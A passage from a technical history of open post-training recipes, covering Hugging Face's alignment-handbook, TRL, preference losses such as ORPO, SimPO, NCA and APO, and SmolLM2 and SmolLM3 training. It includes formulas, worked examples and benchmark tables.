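| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The new data clearly helped on plain prompts, but DPO did not raise the count. SFT alone had already reached the maximum in two columns. Ten prompts are also too few to measure resistance to jailbreaks, and they came from the same collection as the training prompts.

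The safety data did not make the SFT model less helpful. With a 15% share of it, the MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face thinks the gain probably came from imitating the capable Mistral-7B-Instruct model rather than from the principles.

### A new loss: ORPO

In April 2024, Hugging Face, Argilla and the Korean university KAIST released Zephyr 141B, trained with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO replaces the two stages with one and needs no reference model. Its loss adds a preference term to ordinary SFT on the chosen response:

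$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

In this formula, $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ weights the preference term. If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.25 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 1/3, so the odds ratio is 3. The preference term before weighting is then $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29. The SFT part keeps raising the probability of the chosen response, which DPO alone does not guarantee.

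The base model was Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Training on about 7,000 preference pairs took 1.3 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, and the resulting model scored 8.17 on MT-Bench. ORPO could therefore train a very large model with little compute. Judging whether it was a better loss than DPO would require a DPO run on the same model and pairs.

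### What outside researchers changed

SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published in May 2024, is the best-known method developed on the handbook's code. It also drops the reference model, and it scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

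Dividing by the length removes an incentive to prefer long responses. The margin $\gamma$ is how much the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. In the experiments below, the researchers started from SFT models trained on UltraChat, used UltraFeedback pairs for every method, and tuned each method separately. The scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

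| Method | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 |

SimPO's lead over DPO was 6.4 points on Mistral and 3.8 on Llama. But when Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI developed Tülu 3, a much broader open recipe, SimPO did worse than DPO across their tests. They got better results from a DPO loss that kept the reference model and adopted SimPO's division by length. The length correction seems to have held up better than the removal of the reference model.

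SPIN, from Zixiang Chen and colleagues in January 2024, used a DPO-like loss but changed the source of the training pairs. For each of 50,000 UltraChat prompts, it treated the original response as chosen and had the model write the rejected one. After each round, the improved model wrote new responses. SPIN raised the average score of the handbook's Zephyr SFT model on six leaderboard tests from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78.

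The MT-Bench gain is less impressive given that the Zephyr paper's own SFT model scored 6.64, so some of SPIN's improvement may have made up for a weak starting model. According to Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page, the published SFT model was last updated on 10 January 2024, eight days after the SPIN paper appeared, so later papers that name the same model may have used different files.

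Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), by Huayu Chen and colleagues, uses the handbook's setup to address likelihood displacement. For a preference pair with implicit rewards $r_c$ and $r_r$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(r_c)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_c)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_r)$$

In the two earlier cases, DPO's loss was 0.241 whether the chosen response had become more likely or less likely. NCA's loss is 1.147 in the first case and 1.224 in the second, so it favors making the chosen response more likely. In the paper's experiments, NCA kept the chosen responses' probability from falling and did better than DPO on mathematics and coding. The Eurus project later reported a similar advantage in reasoning, but it shared researchers with the NCA paper, so its result is not fully independent support.

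In DiscoPOP, Chris Lu and colleagues automated the search for a loss. A language model generated code for a new loss, and the researchers trained with it and gave the MT-Bench score back to the language model as feedback for its next attempt. The handbook's Gemma 7B recipe supplied a fixed starting model, about 7,000 preference pairs and the other settings.

The best loss in that search scored 7.978 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.888 for DPO. The official Hugging Face model, trained with the same DPO recipe, scored 7.810, so the two DPO models differed by almost as much as DPO and the best new loss. The researchers also tested the most promising losses on other tasks, and Hugging Face notes that their chosen loss outperformed others on film reviews, summarization and AlpacaEval 2. Those tests are stronger evidence than the MT-Bench ranking.

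In a 2025 conference paper, Yuchen Fan and colleagues applied the same approach to SFT. Their method, PoFT, trains the model to give each example response a higher probability than existing chat models do. Responses to which those chat models assign a low probability, which may be poor examples, count for less in training. The code is in a modified copy of the handbook. With the base model and SFT data held fixed, Fan and colleagues report consistent gains over ordinary SFT, and further gains when DPO followed. The drawback is that other models have to score all the training data.

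### Using TRL and being added to it

TRL now includes many methods whose original experiments did not use it, so finding a method's loss function in the library is no evidence that the published results were produced with TRL.

| Method | Original experiments built on TRL or the handbook? | Place in TRL |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Yes | CPO trainer; length correction also in the DPO trainer |
| NCA | Yes | DPO trainer |
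| DiscoPOP | Yes | DPO trainer |
| SPIN | Yes | No loss in the DPO trainer |
| PoFT | Yes | No loss in the DPO trainer |
| IPO | No | DPO trainer |
| KTO | No | Separate trainer |

TRL's version may also differ from the paper's. The length-corrected loss in the DPO trainer is credited to SimPO but keeps DPO's reference model, as Tülu 3 did. The version in *CPO Trainer* is closer to SimPO because it scores responses using only the trained model's probabilities.

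### What a shared setup can and cannot compare

When two runs share a starting model, dataset and code, a difference in their scores is easier to attribute to the loss. A shared recipe can also make software easier to compare. EleutherAI's *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* took its settings from the handbook's Zephyr recipe to compare the speed of its own training library with TRL's.

The results may still apply only to that setup. In the SimPO table, ORPO beat KTO on Mistral but lost to it on Llama. Heavy use of UltraFeedback is another concern, and in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert suspected that something in that dataset "nudges DPO along". GPT-4 is again both teacher and judge, so a loss function can look good by fitting GPT-4's preferences closely.

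Using the same settings for every loss is not necessarily fair either. A beta of 0.1 means something different in DPO, where it multiplies a sum over the whole response, than in SimPO, where it multiplies an average. Researchers have to tune each loss separately, and they have more chances of a lucky run when a new method has more settings, as SimPO does with beta and gamma where DPO has only beta. Repeating runs with different random seeds would show how much of a lead is luck, but it multiplies the compute needed.

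Errors in shared code are harder to notice, because every paper that uses the code can reproduce them. The release that corrected IPO also fixed padding in the DPO trainer and a problem with Mistral models, the family that most of these experiments used. But because the code was open, the IPO researchers were able to find the fault in their loss within weeks. Papers that had already used the faulty version as a baseline would need new runs, since updating TRL does not change their published scores.

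## SmolLM and the changes in TRL, 2024 to 2026

Hugging Face's next family of chat models, SmolLM, began in 2024 and was much smaller than Zephyr. Its later versions range from 135 million to 3 billion parameters. SmolLM2 kept Zephyr's sequence of SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback. For SmolLM3, in July 2025, the team added a reasoning stage, generated its own preference pairs, replaced DPO with a variant of it, and averaged several models at the end.

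### SmolLM and SmolLM2

For the first SmolLM, the team initially ran SFT on WebInstruct, which had seemed like a great dataset. When staff talked to the resulting model, it answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations, because the data was too focused on science. According to *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's long account of how the team trains its models, the team then created Everyday Conversations, a set of about 2,260 casual dialogues that proved crucial for teaching small models basic chat.

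The largest SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters. Its base model outperformed others of its size, but after fine-tuning on public datasets it fell behind the instruction-tuned versions of those models. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes SmolTalk, the dataset the team built to close the gap. For general conversation, the team used Meta's Llama-3.1-405B to generate a million three-turn dialogues, which they filtered. Other parts covered rewriting, summarizing, mathematics, code and tool use. For instructions with strict constraints, the team generated 550,000 examples with Qwen2.5-72B and kept only 36,000 after removing contradictory instructions, wrong responses and overlaps with the IFEval test.

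SFT ran for two epochs at a learning rate of 3e-4. For DPO, the team tried several public preference datasets and found UltraFeedback the most consistent. It improved results on MT-Bench, mathematics and a harder version of MMLU. DPO also ran for two epochs, with a learning rate of 1e-6, batches of 128 pairs, sequences of 1,024 tokens and a beta of 0.5, five times Zephyr's. The two smaller models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, were fine-tuned on a simplified version of SmolTalk that left out tool use and the hardest examples.

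| Test | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 56.7 | 53.5 | 47.4 |
| MT-Bench | 6.13 | 5.48 | 6.52 |
| GSM8K | 48.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 33.5 | 30.5 |

SmolLM2 followed instructions best but came last in coding. Its deficit in school mathematics began in pretraining, since its base model scored only 31.1 on GSM8K, compared with 61.7 for Qwen's. Post-training roughly halved that gap.

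Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM2 with nanotron, its library for large training runs. The alignment-handbook's November 2024 recipe for the SmolLM family runs on TRL.

### SmolLM3: reasoning first, then SFT

SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and two modes. If the system message contains `/think`, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and with `/no_think` it answers directly. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes the training stages in order.

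| Stage | Data | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 11.2 trillion tokens | nanotron |
| Reasoning mid-training | 35 billion tokens, 4 epochs | Probably TRL |
| SFT | 1.8 billion tokens, 4 epochs | TRL |
| Anchored preference optimization (APO) | About 169,000 pairs | TRL |
| Model merging | None | MergeKit |

The developers post-trained SmolLM3 with an internal copy of TRL, which let them add features quickly and move them to the public library later. The mid-training runs very likely also used TRL, since they used Accelerate and DeepSpeed and the playbook describes them in its post-training chapter.

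After pretraining, the model trained on another 100 billion tokens, which extended its context window from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Reasoning mid-training followed, and was meant to teach reasoning in general before SFT taught specific tasks. It used 35 billion tokens from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of worked reasoning, and from NVIDIA data with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The model went through this data four times, for a total of about 140 billion tokens, nearly 20 times as many as it saw in SFT.

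The SFT data had 1 billion tokens of direct answers from 12 datasets and 0.8 billion tokens with reasoning from 10 datasets. Few datasets contained reasoning in everyday chat, in multi-turn conversations or in languages other than English. To fill these gaps, the team had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer prompts from datasets without reasoning in its reasoning mode.

### A large model's answers over a small one's

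For preference training in the direct mode, the team used the existing pairs from Tülu 3. It found no preference data with reasoning, so it gave Tülu 3's prompts to two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. It used the 32-billion-parameter model's responses as the chosen ones and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's as the rejected ones. The team assumed that the larger model was better and did not use a judge to score the responses, whereas GPT-4 had scored those in UltraFeedback.

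Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of labelling in detail in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT model with DPO, using responses from Qwen2.5 3B as chosen and from Qwen2.5 1.5B as rejected. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, well above Qwen2.5 3B's 57.5. Training on the official Tülu 3 pairs, which were built from much stronger models' responses and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments, gave 63.0. When GPT-4o judged the Qwen pairs, it preferred the 3B model's response 80.5% of the time.

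A toy experiment shows how DPO can push a model well beyond its training examples. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses preferred over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When the two-heading responses were preferred instead, it wrote 1.1. DPO had taught the model the direction of the difference, and the model went much further that way than any example. DPO can amplify an irrelevant difference between two responses in the same way.

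The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses also has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate their responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training made the model worse when the 72B model's responses were chosen over those of the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, the probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behavior, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

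SmolLM3's pairs avoid that problem, because a 0.6B model is unlikely to reason better than a trained 3B model. The study also suggests that the 32B model may have been stronger than necessary, because improving the chosen responses added little once they were about as good as the trained model's own. However, those experiments used DPO on an 8B model without long reasoning, so they support SmolLM3's choice of pairs only indirectly.

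### The APO-zero loss

In APO, the loss specifies which way the probability of each response should move. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the right direction depends on whether the chosen response is better than what the model would write itself. If it is, they recommend APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = 1 - \sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

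Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Each is beta times the change in that response's log-probability. The paper leaves out the constant 1, which has no effect on training. The loss starts at 1 and falls when the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely.

APO-zero gives different losses to the two cases that had the same DPO loss of 0.241. With a beta of 0.1, changes of +5 and −8 give rewards of 0.5 and −0.8 and a loss of about 0.688. Changes of −3 and −16 give rewards of −0.3 and −1.6 and a loss of about 0.742. The loss is therefore lower in the case where the chosen response became more likely.

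DPO always pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, whereas APO-zero gives each response its own weight, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is largest when its reward $r$ is near 0. In the second case, the weight is 0.24 for the chosen response and 0.14 for the rejected one, so the next update puts more weight on raising the chosen response than on lowering the rejected one. This makes likelihood displacement less likely but cannot rule it out, because the same parameters produce both responses.

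If the model is already better than the chosen responses, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-down, which lowers both probabilities, the rejected one more than the chosen one. Its loss is $\sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, which gives −0.16 in the first case and −0.36 in the second, so training favors the second outcome instead. Both losses are settings of TRL's DPO trainer, and switching between them takes one line.

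D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used TRL to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs, all with the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives the best change in points over 18 epochs on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Chosen and rejected responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision over Llama's original | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
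| Better over worse of two Llama responses | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| UltraFeedback's responses, mostly from weaker models | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own response over Llama's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The first three rows fit the theory, although picking the best of 18 checkpoints by their results on the test itself inflates every score. The last row shows a risk for recipes like SmolLM3's. The chosen responses were far better than the model's own, yet every preference loss lowered the score, while plain SFT on those responses raised it by 2.45 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the responses differed in too many irrelevant ways. SmolLM3's rejected responses came from a third, much weaker model rather than from SmolLM3 itself, which may be why its training went better.

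### Merging to recover long context

After APO, SmolLM3 was better at mathematics, coding and chat but worse on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. Hugging Face traced the decline to reasoning mid-training. APO could not repair it because its training examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens.

The team fixed the problem without more training. It first averaged the weights of several APO checkpoints into a "soup", and then mixed in a mid-training checkpoint that was still good at long texts:

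$$\theta_{\text{final}} = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{soup}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{mid}}$$

The formula applies to every weight. If a weight is 0.030 in the soup and 0.010 in the checkpoint, it becomes 0.028. Averaging can work because both models descend from the same base model, so their weights still play similar roles. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Because the published model includes this merge, a user who reproduces only the TRL stages will get a different model.

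### What the trial runs found

Before the final runs, the team tested individual choices on SmolLM3 itself, mostly with one epoch of SFT on about 97,000 examples. Hugging Face reports the results in the playbook.

Packing joins several short examples into one long sequence, which avoids wasting computation on filler tokens. It made training three to five times faster, but it also put up to 33 times as many tokens into each update, so an epoch had fewer updates. At a batch size of 128, the IFEval score dropped noticeably. The team recommends packing for large datasets but suggests trying without it on small ones.

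SFT learning rates of 3e-6 and 1e-5 gave the best average scores, and scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell sharply at rates above 1e-5. Training for five epochs instead of one raised the average score by a few points but nearly doubled the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, in reasoning mode.

**Mid-training** had the largest effect. After SFT on the same data, a mid-trained model scored nearly three times as high on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench in reasoning mode as a model without mid-training, and 10 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When answering directly, it still scored about 4 to 6 points higher on the reasoning tests.

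**Preference loss.** APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT model and did best overall on other tests. The preference pairs in this trial were about following instructions, so a large gain on IFEval was to be expected, and the results on the other tests are stronger evidence for APO-zero.

The best learning rates for preference training were around a tenth of the SFT rate, and higher ones hurt the reasoning mode. The team chose 1e-6, a twentieth of its SFT rate of 2e-5. Zephyr's preference learning rate had been a fortieth of its SFT rate.

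Of the beta values tried between 0.01 and 0.99, 0.1 worked best in both modes, while lower values left the model worse than before preference training. A low beta lets the model move further from the reference model, so the result suggests that the model moved too far. Hugging Face instead concludes that matching the preference data mattered more than staying close to the reference model, which gets the role of beta backwards.

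Scores were fairly stable between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs, though they declined somewhat in reasoning mode above 100,000. A team with a small budget could therefore start with a few thousand pairs.

### Two bugs

An early version of SmolLM3 did well on the benchmarks but ignored every request to play a character, such as a pirate. This happened because a processing script had emptied the custom instructions field in every training example. The model was trained on conversations in which a vampire gave technical support while the system message described the model as a helpful assistant named SmolLM. As a result, it learned to switch character at random. Nearly two-thirds of the examples in the training mixture came from a dataset meant to teach the use of system messages.

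Fixing the script did not change the benchmark scores, because the tests' instructions were in the user's message and a model could pass without using the system message. The team found the fault only by chatting with the model, as it had with the first SmolLM's equations.

The second bug appeared during mid-training, when aging graphics cards kept overheating and stopping the runs. The team suspected DeepSpeed and switched to data parallelism through Accelerate, a simpler way of dividing the work. The runs became somewhat more stable, but the loss was very different because Accelerate was keeping the weights and gradients in BF16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. In BF16, a weight near 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 0.00002, typical for the learning rate in use, leaves it unchanged. The team went back to DeepSpeed and saved checkpoints often enough that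 a crash lost little progress.

### SmolLM3's scores in July 2025

| Test | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 36.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.2 | 30.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 41.7 |

Reasoning roughly quadrupled the AIME score but added only 6 points on GPQA, where knowledge counts for more. It also lengthened the median response to AIME problems from about 2,000 tokens to about 16,000. At its release, SmolLM3 outperformed Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B in direct mode, but the larger Qwen3 4B generally scored higher than SmolLM3 in both modes.

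### From fixed pairs to GRPO

The team left out reinforcement learning, mainly for lack of time, and tried it after the release with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek used this method to train R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores each one, for example by comparing it with the known solution. GRPO turns the rewards $R_i$ into advantages:

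$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In GRPO, if 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO does not need PPO's value function, because the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes settings modelled on R1, with 16 answers per prompt and rule-based rewards.

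The SmolLM3 team applied GRPO to the direct mode, using mathematics problems with verified answers. Scores rose, but responses grew longer as the model started to reason at length, with interjections such as "Wait", which the direct mode was supposed to avoid. The team then subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. With a limit of 3,000 tokens and a 500-token buffer, an answer of 2,750 tokens would lose 0.5 and anything over 3,000 would lose 1. Limits of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens worked best, and nearly doubled the direct mode's AIME score compared with APO. Training both modes together remained unstable.

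### TRL v1.0 and after

On 31 March 2026, Hugging Face released TRL v1.0. By then the library had more than 75 methods and about 3 million downloads a month. Projects such as Unsloth and Axolotl were built on its trainers, so a renamed setting in TRL could break their software.

Version 1.0 therefore divides the library into a stable part and an experimental part. The stable part includes SFT, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and the related method RLOO, and its version numbers show when an update may break existing code. The experimental part, which users import from `trl.experimental`, can change at any time. It includes ORPO, which the alignment-handbook used for Zephyr 141B. PPO, the method TRL was written for, is not listed among the stable trainers. A method moves to the stable part if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it.

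TRL can spread training over many machines, but it has no built-in tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix calculations between GPUs. veRL, a library focused on reinforcement learning, supports tensor parallelism and other ways of dividing a model, and its developers have tested it on a model with 671 billion parameters. But veRL is much harder to set up and has no trainers for preference pairs. TRL's limits matter little for a model of SmolLM3's size.

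For GRPO, TRL's usual loop generates answers, scores them and only then updates the model, so the GPUs that train the model sit idle until the longest answer is finished, which can take a while with reasoning models. Hugging Face had an early design for asynchronous GRPO, in which some GPUs generate answers continuously while others train the model. According to the playbook, libraries that already work this way can be four to five times faster. But some answers then come from a slightly older version of the model, so the training has to correct for that.

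Later TRL releases in 2026 also favored methods that train a model on its own output. Version 1.11.0 added a trainer for on-policy distillation to the stable part of the library, according to von Werra. In this method, the student writes the responses and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every next token. The Qwen team had found that this took much less compute than reinforcement learning. One of its Qwen3 models scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning. Version 1.12.0 was out by around the end of August 2026. In June, Hugging Face's page *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner* still listed SmolLM3 as the team's featured text model.
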